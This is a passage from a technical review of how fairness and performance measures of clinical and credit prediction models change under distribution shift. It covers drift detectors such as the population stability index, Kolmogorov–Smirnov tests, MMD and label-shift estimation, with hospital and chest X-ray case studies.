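where $\Delta p$ is the change in each group's base rate. If the slope is 0.7 in one group and 0.5 in the other, a 5-point rise in the first group's base rate has to coincide with a 7-point rise in the second's. A looser remark in the paper suggests that it is enough for both base rates to change in the same proportion, but the proof of the theorem requires the condition above. With a slope of 0.7 in both groups, doubling a base rate of 10% adds 7 points to the selection rate, and doubling one of 20% adds 14.

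The odds formula gives a similar condition for precision, which stays equal between the two groups only if the odds of the outcome change by the same factor in both.

Asiaee and Aryan confirmed the pattern on simulated data. The error-rate gap stayed near 0.03 however far they moved the base rates, while the selection-rate gap grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. Because they built the data to satisfy their assumption, the experiment checks the algebra but doesn't show how often real shifts are of this kind. It also shows that correcting the wrong gap can widen the other. When they gave each group its own threshold to restore equal selection rates, the selection-rate gap fell from 0.106 to 0.020, but the error-rate gap (the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates) rose from 0.029 to about 0.15.

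The result also depends on the threshold staying fixed. A hospital that raises its threshold to keep alerts manageable will lower the true positive rate in every group, perhaps by different amounts.

### Shifts that change the error rates

The assumption fails when the mix of cases among people who have the outcome changes. Suppose a model catches 90% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, such as infections without fever. If 20% of a group's cases are hard, its true positive rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. If hard cases rise to 50%, the rate falls to 65%, even if the group's base rate stays the same. With a base rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 10%, the selection rate falls only from 17% to 15.5%, which is easy to overlook on a chart.

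Covariate shift can also create a gap in error rates between groups, even when every predicted probability is correct. In one hypothetical group, 80% of patients have a 5% chance of the outcome and 20% have a 40% chance. A model that predicts these chances exactly and flags only the higher-risk patients has a true positive rate of 67% and a false positive rate of 14%. If the higher-risk patients grow to 40% of the group, these rates rise to 84% and 30%. Both rates would then be much lower in a group that kept the original mix, although the predicted probabilities are correct for both groups.

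Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, prove a general version of this. The best possible model does not guarantee equal performance on every measure under any of the standard kinds of group difference that they examined. They conclude that unequal performance is unreliable evidence of unfairness when the data are representative but the groups' circumstances differ.

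*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), which proposes a fairness measure for models that allocate care, supports a different conclusion about the example above. It defines fairness as giving people with comparable clinical need a comparable chance of being correctly prioritised. By that standard, a sick patient in the unchanged group is worse off, with a 67% chance of a flag instead of 84%, even though the probabilities are accurate. Both positions are coherent, because Pfohl and colleagues ask whether the predictions are as good as they could be, while *Towards Fair Predictions* is concerned with who gets help. A team that cares about who gets help should monitor true positive rates, but it should not assume that retraining will close the gap. It may need better inputs or a different threshold.

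The table shows how the figures for one group respond to each kind of shift if the model and its threshold stay fixed.

| What changes | Selection rate | True and false positive rates | Precision | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group's share of people scored | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Label shift | Changes | Same | Changes | Worsens |
| Covariate shift | Usually changes | Usually change | Usually changes | Same, if the probabilities were right for all inputs |
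| Concept shift with the same mix of inputs | Same | Usually change | Usually changes | Usually worsens |

The selection rate is the easiest group measure to monitor because it can be computed without outcomes, but it cannot move if the only change is in what the inputs mean (last row). A change in group mix (first row) can move overall accuracy, and it moves the overall selection rate too. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives the example of a model that selects 80% of one group and 40% of another. The overall rate can lie anywhere between the two, depending on the group mix, while the gap stays at 40 points.

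### Real shifts in medicine

Real shifts seldom fit one row of the table. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022), researchers trained a model on about 12,000 American teledermatology cases to identify skin conditions from photographs. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on American test data and 12.86 on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

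To find out why, Schrouff and colleagues drew a diagram of which variables influence which, then tested each variable for a difference between the two countries after reweighting the data to balance the variables that influence it. Every variable they tested differed. The Colombian patients were older. Three skin conditions differed in prevalence even among people of the same age and sex, and the images differed too. Among older women with one type of growth, for instance, the median case had five photographs instead of three. With all of these changing at once, no theorem guarantees that a model's fairness, by any of the usual measures, will carry over from one country to the other.

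Their second model predicted which intensive care patients would stay more than three days. They trained it on general units and tested it on cardiac units in the same hospital. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 point to 2.7 points. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit, so a chart of that gap would have shown no change, even though the ranking of the age groups had changed. The model did relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units.

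Schrouff and colleagues also adjusted this model's predictions to equalise true and false positive rates across age groups in the general units. The adjustment almost eliminated the gap in those units but widened it from 0.05 to 0.16 in the cardiac units.

The study compares places, and moving from general to cardiac intensive care is a more abrupt change than most models undergo in a year. The tests also depend on a correct diagram and can miss a shift when there are few cases. The study is still good evidence that compound shifts occur, and that a model's error rates can diverge between groups without a single large cause.

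### Choosing a measure from the harm

The most useful first question is what happens to a person the model flags. If a flag brings help, the people harmed are mostly those the model misses. *KAISEN* gives the example of readmission scores, which hospitals use to decide who gets home nursing visits and early follow-up. A false alarm wastes a nurse's time, whereas a missed patient goes home without support, so the paper prioritizes the gap between groups in missed cases. For sepsis alerts, it prioritizes missed cases at a fixed alarm rate. Fixing the rate matters because any model can miss fewer patients by sounding more alarms, until nurses stop responding to them.

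If a flag brings a burden, such as a fraud investigation, the false positive rate deserves priority. Some flags can bring either a benefit or a burden. A high predicted risk of death may get a patient into intensive care sooner, but it may also prompt a premature conversation about ending treatment. *KAISEN* points out that the intensity of treatment at the end of life already differs by race, so a higher false positive rate in one group could worsen that inequality. The Toronto hospital whose homeless patients received many more resuscitation orders after its warning system's alerts would have reason to watch both the false positive and false negative rates.

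Calibration within each group matters most when people use the predicted probability itself, as surgeons do when they tell a patient the risk of an operation. If the recorded outcome results from unequal treatment, every measure based on it reflects that inequality, so selection rates may be the better guide. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, which found 62 fairness measures in 41 publications, only 18 of them designed for healthcare.

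Matos and colleagues advise against measures that mix different kinds of error. They recommend reporting true and false positive rates separately and not using accuracy gaps at all. The surgical models are evidence against accuracy gaps, because when outcomes are rare, these gaps come almost entirely from false alarms. Matos and colleagues also prefer measures that need no threshold, because thresholds are often arbitrary. That preference is sound for validating a new model but weaker for monitoring one in use, because a deployed model usually has a threshold, and people just above it are treated differently from people just below.

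Only one of the 62 measures tries to capture whether decisions do more good than harm. It builds on net benefit, which is

$$p \times \text{TPR} - (1-p) \times \text{FPR} \times w$$

where $w$ is the odds at the decision threshold. Acting at a 20% risk means $w = 0.25$, so four false alarms count as much as one correct flag. In the earlier example, net benefit is 0.058 at a base rate of 10% and 0.14 at 20%. It more than doubles with no change in the model's error rates, simply because there are more cases to catch. A gap in net benefit between groups with different base rates therefore needs careful interpretation.

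A team can set alarms on the one or two measures closest to the harm and chart the others without alarms. If an alarm on precision goes off, and the selection rate has changed but the error rates have not, label shift is the first explanation to check.

### Setting a baseline

A gap of zero is often the wrong baseline. In the surgical data, the readmission model's true positive rate was 14 points lower for women from the start. An alarm set at a 5-point gap would have gone off on the first day and stayed on. One set at a 5-point change from the starting gap would never have gone off, leaving the 14-point gap unflagged for ten years. A monitoring plan therefore needs one limit on change since deployment and another on how badly the model may perform for any group.

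The baseline should come from the place where the organisation uses the model. A gap of 1.05 points between age groups in American skin images would have been a poor baseline for Colombia. The baseline should also stay fixed. If a team compares each quarter only with the previous one, a gap that grows by one point a quarter will never breach a two-point limit on change, even though it will have grown by 12 points after three years.

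Part of a performance gap may reflect the kinds of cases in each group. To estimate that part, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population, giving more weight to people whose inputs resemble those of the group in question. They then compare the model's performance on this reweighted population with its performance on the group. If the two match, the difference in inputs accounts for the gap. In US census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity, inputs explained more of the differences for a model predicting income than for one predicting enrolment in public health insurance. A monitoring team could use the same calculation to compare a group with its own past.

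However, the method can make a bad model look acceptable. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that if a model that ignores group membership performs poorly on a certain kind of patient, and one group has more of those patients, reweighting will "explain" the whole gap. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute draws the same distinction between gaps that arise because a group's cases are harder and gaps that arise because training favoured the majority, which developers may be able to correct. An explained gap is therefore a reason to investigate how the model handles that kind of patient, and it may still be unacceptable.

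### Setting a tolerance

Clinicians and patients can discuss whether a tolerance is acceptable much more easily when it is expressed as a number of people. For example, if 400 women a year return to a hospital within 30 days of discharge, a fall of 5 percentage points in the model's true positive rate for women means it misses 20 more of them a year.

Rules of thumb are a poor substitute. The best known is the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines. Under it, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. In the example at the start of this section, 17% is 71% of 24%, so the model fails the rule once the base rate changes. Matos and colleagues note that the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient to capture US law on disparate impact (practices that disadvantage a group without intending to). Ratios can also hide large differences in error rates. True positive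 rates of 98% and 96% have a ratio close to one, but the model misses positive cases twice as often in the second group.

Statistical significance cannot determine how large a gap to tolerate, because it depends on the size of the group as well as the size of the gap. In *KAISEN*'s synthetic data, covering 15 ways of dividing patients, the number of significant results had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap. The correlation rose to 0.78 when the gap was divided by the smallest one the test could reliably detect. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the opposite mistake of applying one fixed limit to every group, which flags random noise in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes using different tests for small and large groups, and stating the smallest disparity that the data could reveal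 for each, so that readers can tell whether there is no gap or too few people to detect one.

### Watching levels as well as gaps

If the true positive rate falls from 80% to 65% in both groups, the gap remains zero while the model gets worse for everyone. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that predict death in hospital. Reweighting the training data brought false positive rates close to zero for every ethnic group, both sexes and all types of insurance, but the true positive rate dropped sharply, so the model missed many of the patients who died. A chart of false positive gaps would show only the improvement.

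A gap can also close because the model gets worse for the better-served group, as happened with the pneumonia model's calibration for men. Researchers call this levelling down. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) criticises a measure that compares only the best-served and worst-served groups, because making the model worse for the best-served group can improve the score without helping anyone. The paper also finds that common methods for making models fairer level down more when groups are defined by combinations of characteristics, such as sex and ethnicity.

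The size of a gap needs to be interpreted alongside each group's performance. Matos and colleagues compare an AUROC of 0.90 in one group and 0.80 in another with 0.70 and 0.60. The gap is the same, but in the second case the model may be too weak to use for either group. A chart with one line per group and the minimum acceptable performance marked shows both the gap and whether the model is good enough for each group. It would also have shown the age groups in intensive care switching order.

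### Which groups to compare

Separate checks by sex and by age can both miss a serious gap. Suppose a model's true positive rate is 90% for younger men and older women, but 70% for older men and younger women, and the four groups have equal numbers of cases. The rate is then 80% for men, women, younger people and older people, so the gap appears only when the groups are defined by both sex and age.

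However, combining characteristics quickly produces many small groups. Five ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 groups, and a hospital that records 100 outcomes in a quarter would have an average of 2.5 in each. The sample sizes these groups need also affect how often to check them. *KAISEN* deals with this by choosing three combinations in advance, which is a sensible compromise if the choice is based on known inequalities or on how the organisation uses the model. Groups can also be defined by non-demographic characteristics, since a shift may first affect patients from a newly acquired clinic or those scanned on a particular machine.

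Some of the groups a model serves badly will be ones nobody thought to monitor. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, propose searching the data for these groups, focusing on calibration. A simple search of this kind calculates the difference between each person's outcome and predicted probability, then fits a decision tree that splits people by the characteristics that best separate high average differences from low ones. One resulting group might be patients over 75 with kidney disease and no recent blood test, for whom the model predicts an average risk of 10% when the true figure is 18%.

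Any such search will find something, because it picks out the most extreme results. If a team tests 200 groups in which the model works well, about 10 will look significant at the usual 5% level. The team has to check each discovery on data that the search did not use. It should then keep the group's definition fixed and monitor that group over time. Repeating the search every month would produce a new worst group each time, and the team could not tell whether anything had changed.

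### When group data are missing

All of this assumes that the organisation knows who belongs to which group, as Asiaee and Aryan state explicitly. This assumption is often false, as it was for race in the evaluation of the Toronto warning system.

Asking people which group they belong to is usually best, particularly for ethnicity, where a person's own answer is the normal standard. But some people decline, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. If the share of blank answers rises from 5% to 20%, a group's figures can change just because different people are answering, so "not stated" is worth tracking as a separate group. Datasets also differ in who records this information. In the skin study by Schrouff and colleagues, clinicians recorded most patients' sex in the American data, while the Colombian patients reported their own.

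Surveying a sample of the people scored avoids collecting sensitive data from everyone, and the organisation can keep the answers away from staff who make decisions. But the sample may include too few people from a small group to estimate its error rates reliably. For example, if 2,000 people respond, 15% of them belong to the smaller group and 5% of that group have the outcome, the group's true positive rate is estimated from 15 people.

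Organisations with neither option sometimes infer group membership from names and addresses. The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the ethnic make-up of people in the census who share the person's surname, then adjusts for where the person lives. If 30% of people with a surname belong to a group, and members of that group are four times as likely as others to live in this person's neighbourhood, the estimated probability that the person belongs to the group rises from 30% to 63%. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group.

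Errors in the inferred labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true positive rate is 80% for one group and 60% for the other, and 80% of the people given each label really belong to that group. The measured rates will be 76% and 64%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. This holds if the labelling errors are unrelated to how well the model works for a person, but they may well be related. Members of a minority who live in mixed neighbourhoods are easy to mislabel. If the model also works better for them, the correctly labelled members will be those it serves worst, and the measured gap can be too large.

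The labels can also become less accurate over time. If neighbourhoods become more mixed and the share of correct labels falls from 80% to 70%, the measured gap in the example shrinks from 12 points to 8, although neither the model nor the true gap has changed. Collecting self-reported data from a small sample every year or two would show whether the labels are still accurate.

### What the law permits

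Rules on holding data about protected characteristics for bias testing vary by country and sector. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

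That exception is for providers, meaning those who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. A hospital or city that only uses someone else's model would need another legal basis. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to users of AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk category, so a monitoring team should check the current text before relying on it.

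Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has a condition for equality monitoring that covers data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. It applies to organisations that use models as well as those that build them. These organisations may not use the data to make decisions about particular individuals, and must stop processing a person's data for this purpose if that person objects in writing.

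The United States has no general ban on recording race and ethnicity, and its hospitals routinely do so. But Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from asking most applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex. It requires them to ask home-loan applicants about ethnicity, race and sex, and it allows such questions in a voluntary self-test of whether the lender complies with the law. The ban is largely why inferring race and ethnicity from names and addresses became common for car loans and credit cards. A lender that collects data on race for a self-test still may not use it to decide who gets a loan, which rules out the race-specific thresholds that would restore equal selection rates after a shift.

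## Detecting changes in inputs and scores before outcomes are known

According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023), lenders usually define default as three missed payments within twelve months. A bank may therefore wait a year to learn whether its predictions were right. The time between a prediction and the recording of its outcome is called the label delay. The bank has the applicants' incomes, debts and scores on the day it makes the prediction, so it can immediately compare them with its reference data, the labelled records from an earlier period. It may then notice a change in its applicants months before any of them default.

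### Data-quality checks

The simplest checks confirm that the data are recent and that every field is present, has the right type and falls within a plausible range. For example, a rule that blood glucose must lie between 20 and 1,000 milligrams per decilitre would reject a reading of 5 on the first day after a laboratory changed its units. Leest and colleagues call this data validation and distinguish it from drift detection, which looks for real changes in the world. They report that engineers also write looser rules, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent, and often document them only in chat messages or personal notes.

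These checks work on a single record, but someone has to know the rules, and a fault that produces plausible values will pass. Missing values need care because many systems fill them in automatically. For example, the Toronto mortality model of Subasri and colleagues replaced a missing test result with the patient's previous one. If a laboratory feed breaks, the filled-in values will look normal, so a team should count missing values before the software fills them in.

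### The population stability index

Valid records can still come from a different mix of people. Lenders usually measure this with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides an input, or the score itself, into $k$ bins and compares each bin's share of the reference data, $q_j$, with its share of the current data, $P_j$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (P_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}$$

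The index is zero if all the shares match. If 50% of applicants used to have low incomes, 30% middle and 20% high, and the shares are now 40%, 35% and 25%, the index is 0.04.

The usual cutoffs come from a 1994 textbook on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. The book treats an index below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and anything higher as a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, instead sets the upper cutoff at 0.2. If 20% of the values of a yes/no input are yes at first, the index reaches 0.1 when that share rises to about 34%, and 0.25 when it rises to about 43%.

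Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that these cutoffs have no statistical justification, because the index also depends on the number of bins and the sample sizes. If nothing has changed, and the samples contain $n$ reference records and $m$ current ones, then

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\text{PSI}$$

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, which has an average of $k-1$. With ten bins and a very large reference sample, chance alone therefore gives an average index of about $9/m$. That is 0.18 for a batch of 50 people and 0.0009 for a batch of 10,000. A cutoff of 0.1 would cause constant false alarms at a small clinic, while at a large bank it would be more than a hundred times the noise.

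*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) reports the same problem in a simulation. Singh drew one batch a day for 30 days from an unchanged dataset of American adults and their incomes, and set the cutoff at 0.2. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with batches of 100, on fewer than two days with batches of 200, and on none with batches of 300.

The cutoffs can also be too high. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan customers and shifted six of their ten attributes by five percentage points each. The average predicted chance of default rose from 9.92% to 10.67%, yet the index stayed below 0.03 for all six attributes. The index exceeded the cutoff for only one attribute, whose distribution had not changed. One of that attribute's bins was empty in one sample, which made the index infinite. Analysts often merge bins to avoid this. Ba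 recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite.

### Kolmogorov–Smirnov and chi-square tests

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test suits numerical inputs and needs no bins. At each value, it compares the share of people at or below that value in the two samples, and the test statistic is the largest difference. If 30% of reference patients were under 50 and 42% of current patients are, the statistic is at least 0.12. The chi-square test suits categories with no natural order, such as the branch where someone applied. It compares the observed count in each category, $O$, with the count $E$ expected if both samples came from the same population, and adds up $(O-E)^2/E$. Both tests produce a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed.

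With large samples, these tests detect changes that are too small to matter. Random variation shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, while a real difference stays the same size. With 1,000 records in each sample, a KS difference of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. With 100,000 in each, a difference of about 0.6 points is significant. The population is never exactly the same from one month to the next, so a test with enough records will nearly always reject the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

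Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a customer base that goes from 50% to 50.5% male, with 100,000 people in each sample. They calculate a p-value of 0.15%, treating the reference share as exactly known. Allowing for chance in both samples raises the p-value to about 2.5%, so the change is still statistically significant, although no lender would act on it. Ignoring the noise in the reference sample can distort other tests more. Ba calculates that with five bins and samples of equal size, it raises the false alarm rate of a 5% test on the stability index to about 31%.

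An alarm rule therefore needs a minimum size of change as well as a p-value. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measuring the overlap between the two distributions, which is easy to explain. The overlap is the sum, over all bins, of the smaller of the two shares. In the income example it is 90%, so 10% of people would have to change bins to restore the old distribution.

### Tests on all inputs together

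Testing inputs one at a time misses changes in how they combine. Suppose fever and a high white-cell count each occur in half of a hospital's patients, and the two used to occur independently. If they now always occur together, each still occurs in half of patients, so separate tests on each input would not detect the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a function $k$ that scores the similarity of two records, from 1 for identical ones to nearly 0 for very different ones. The calculation is

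$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(\text{old},\text{old}')} + \overline{k(\text{new},\text{new}')} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{old},\text{new})}$$

where each bar is an average over pairs. If the two samples come from the same population, old records resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the analyst shuffles the records between the two samples many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a result at least as large. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records, so the method is slow on large samples. It also depends on a good choice of similarity function.

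Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The analyst trains it on half of each sample and tests it on the other half. If the two samples are the same size and it classifies significantly more than 50% of the test records correctly, the samples differ. Staff can then inspect the records it most confidently labels as new, which look least like the old data. The changes it can detect depend on the type of classifier. A plain logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each input, so it would miss the change in fever and white-cell counts.

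### Comparing the detectors

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the best-known comparison of shift detectors. The researchers altered two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects, by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one class. They then counted how often each detector detected the change at the 5% significance level. Some detectors used the raw pixels, and others used a compressed version of the image, such as the class probabilities predicted by an image-recognition model.

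| Detector | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's predicted probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Classifier telling old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Monitoring the model's own predictions worked best, and every deployed model already produces them. The percentages are averages over the shifts the researchers chose to simulate, so a different selection could change the ranking. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) uses the KS and MMD results as a benchmark and reproduces them.

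Rabanser and colleagues also found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this difference did not harm the model.

Singh compared detectors on tabular data, which is closer to what lenders and hospitals use. After Singh raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years, KS tests raised an alarm on as many as 90% of days and a classifier on at most 46%, while MMD with default settings detected almost nothing. Changing a single input is the easiest case for KS tests, which examine each input separately, so the result is weak evidence about changes spread over many inputs. Singh also concludes that correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms, but the paper's tables give identical counts with and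 without the correction. KS tests raised false alarms on an average of less than 0.5 days in 30, although a single uncorrected 5% test would do so on 1.5 days, so the software may already have been applying a correction.

### Changes confined to a small group

Suppose a group makes up 5% of the people a model scores, and the share of its members with some yes/no feature rises from 20% to 60%. Within the group, the stability index is

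$$0.4 \times \ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} + (-0.4) \times \ln\frac{0.4}{0.8} \approx 0.72$$

which is far above any customary cutoff. If the feature stays at 20% among everyone else, its overall share rises only from 20% to 22%, and the overall index is

$$0.02 \times \ln\frac{0.22}{0.20} + (-0.02) \times \ln\frac{0.78}{0.80} \approx 0.002$$

The group's change is 20 times smaller in the overall figures, but the index is about 300 times smaller, because for small changes it grows with the square of the change. A drop in the group's accuracy shrinks only in proportion to the group's share. So does the mismatch measured by overlap, which falls from 40% within the group to 2% overall. The overall index is therefore an especially poor way to find a problem in a minority group.

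A significance test on everyone would need about 3,200 people for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 20% to 22%. A test within the group would need about 12 members, who would be among the first 240 people scored. Monitoring should therefore check inputs and scores separately for each group that matters.

Checking each group separately can produce more false alarms. A fixed cutoff works poorly for small groups because an index with ten bins averages 0.18 by chance in a group of 50. Using two or three bins and setting the cutoff from the chi-square distribution avoids most of this problem. Testing 14 inputs in eight groups also takes 112 comparisons, of which five or six on average will look significant at the 5% level even if nothing has changed. A team can make fewer comparisons by testing the score in every group but only the most influential inputs. Repeating the checks every week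 adds more false alarms, which sequential tests can limit.

### Estimating a base rate from predictions

Under label shift, the model's true and false positive rates stay fixed, so one can calculate the new base rate from the share of people it flags. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) independently developed this method for modern machine learning in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. Epidemiologists had used the same estimator since the 1960s.

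The calculation starts from the confusion matrix, the table of how often the model flags people with and without the outcome in the reference data. Suppose the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate 10%. If the model now flags 24% of people, the base rate $p$ must satisfy

$$0.24 = 0.80\,p + 0.10\,(1-p)$$

so $p = (0.24-0.10)/(0.80-0.10) = 20\%$. If the base rate was 10% in the reference data, the outcome has become twice as common, and the organisation knows this before it has recorded a single new outcome. With more than two classes, there is one such equation for each class, and the analyst solves them together.

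The estimate is less precise than the share of people flagged, because the calculation divides any error in that share by the difference between the two rates. With 1,000 people, the 95% margin in this example is about 4 points either way. If the rates were 20 points apart, the margin would be about 13 points. If the rates were equal, the model's flags would contain no information about the outcome and the method would fail. The outcome must also have occurred in the reference data.

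*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two refinements. One builds the confusion matrix from predicted probabilities instead of yes/no flags. The other chooses the base rates that make the new predictions most likely, but it treats the model's probabilities as correct, so poor calibration can bias its estimates.

A more serious problem is that the method produces an estimate even when the shift is of another kind. In the earlier group, the model flagged only the higher-risk 20% of patients, with a true positive rate of 67% and a false positive rate of 14%. If the higher-risk patients grow to 40% of the group, the true base rate rises from 12% to 19%, but the model flags 40% of patients and the formula gives a base rate of 50%. The formula assumes that the true and false positive rates stay fixed, and this shift in the inputs changes them. A faulty data feed that sets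 off extra flags would also look like an outbreak.

Some violations of the label shift assumption are easy to detect. If the model flags 8% of people, less than its false positive rate of 10%, the formula gives a negative base rate. A stricter check uses the whole range of scores. Under label shift, the current distribution of scores must be a mixture of two reference distributions, one for people with the outcome and one for people without it. If no mixture fits, something else has changed. A good fit supports label shift but does not prove it.

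The calculation should use each group's own error rates. If a group's true and false positive rates are 60% and 5%, and the model flags 16% of its members, its base rate is 20%. Using the rates of 80% and 10% from the first example would give 9%.

### The Toronto hospitals

Subasri and colleagues tested monitoring without outcomes on records from 2010 to 2020 of 143,049 patients on general medicine wards. Their model used 91 inputs to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. After trying several detectors on artificial shifts, they chose maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) applied to the model's predictions. They simulated live monitoring by moving a 14-day window through old records, so no clinician responded to the alarms.

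The detector detected shifts between age groups and for patients admitted from nursing homes, but none between men and women. It detected no shift when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but with the 14-day window it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. Pooling several months probably diluted a brief change, much as pooling all patients dilutes a change in one group.

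The researchers needed the recorded deaths to determine how performance had changed, because an alarm did not show this. When they moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07, but a related measure that gives more weight to precision fell by 0.26.

Subasri and colleagues report that retraining the model after alarms raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. This is hard to believe. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, yet the paper elsewhere gives AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the diagnostic groups it describes. The paper is also inconsistent about whether BNP or D-dimer testing changed first, so its account of those alarms cannot show how quickly the detector responded.

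### Chest X-rays and the arrival of Covid-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, near Toronto. Their model detected 14 conditions. They compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one by applying MMD to compressed versions of the images together with the model's predictions. When Covid-19 arrived, the model's average AUROC barely changed, but the detector belatedly raised an alarm.

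Long windows explain some of this kind of delay, since a 30-day window contains mostly old images for the first two weeks after a change. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes another monitor with a 30-day window. It failed to raise an alarm in 27 of the 479 windows counted from 10 March 2020, when Massachusetts declared a state of emergency, and all 27 fell within the first 30 days.

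The steady AUROC in Mississauga is only weak evidence that the shift was harmless. The reference answers came from software that read radiologists' reports, and the new kind of patient may have affected that software too. The AUROC is also an average over 14 conditions. In a separate experiment, Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites and found that average measures moved by less than 3%, while results for individual conditions varied more.

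Kore and colleagues also replaced part of a sample of 4,000 images with images from one group of patients. Replacing 5% with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. They could not explain the difference and warn that such detectors may protect some groups less well than others. For men, it took 40%, and the detector never raised an alarm for them with samples of 500. If half of the original patients were men, a 40% replacement brings their share to 70%. A chi-square test on the sex recorded in the patients' files would usually detect that change with about 100 patients in each sample. A hospital that records age, sex and site should therefore compare patient counts for each before it turns to image analysis.

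### What an input alarm implies about errors

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed that an alarm can be correct even when no prediction has changed. A neural network turns an image into a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into predictions. In two chest X-ray models, the researchers altered these numbers only in ways that don't affect the last layer's outputs, which stayed the same to 13 decimal places. MMD raised an alarm in all six tests when applied to the internal numbers and in none when applied to the outputs.

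The researchers then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The average change in predicted probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) would worsen, while the internal measures did no better than guessing the average increase. However, an internal measure best predicted the loss of AUROC. The alterations were artificial. Both models also fell short of the study's quality threshold, but repeating the first experiment with two better models gave the same result.

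An alarm is weaker evidence of harm if the detector also alarms often during harmless shifts. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, for models that process radio signals, a detector that monitored the inputs raised an alarm in 38% of periods when errors had grown substantially and in 31% of periods when they had not. If one period in ten is harmful, an alarm from that detector raises the probability of harm only from 10% to 12%. A hospital's detector may do better or worse, and the hospital can find out only by comparing past alarms with outcomes once they are known.

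The absence of an alarm can be just as uninformative. If concept shift occurs with no change in the mix of inputs, the inputs and scores have the same distribution before and after, so no test that uses only them can do better than chance, however large the sample. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) demonstrates this by gradually weakening the link between one input and the outcome. The model's precision fell substantially, but the KS tests detected no change and the few alarms from other monitors were sampling noise. *What Changed?* (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish old data from new. The classifier detected covariate shift within 1,000 records but missed every concept shift in two standard sets of simulated data.

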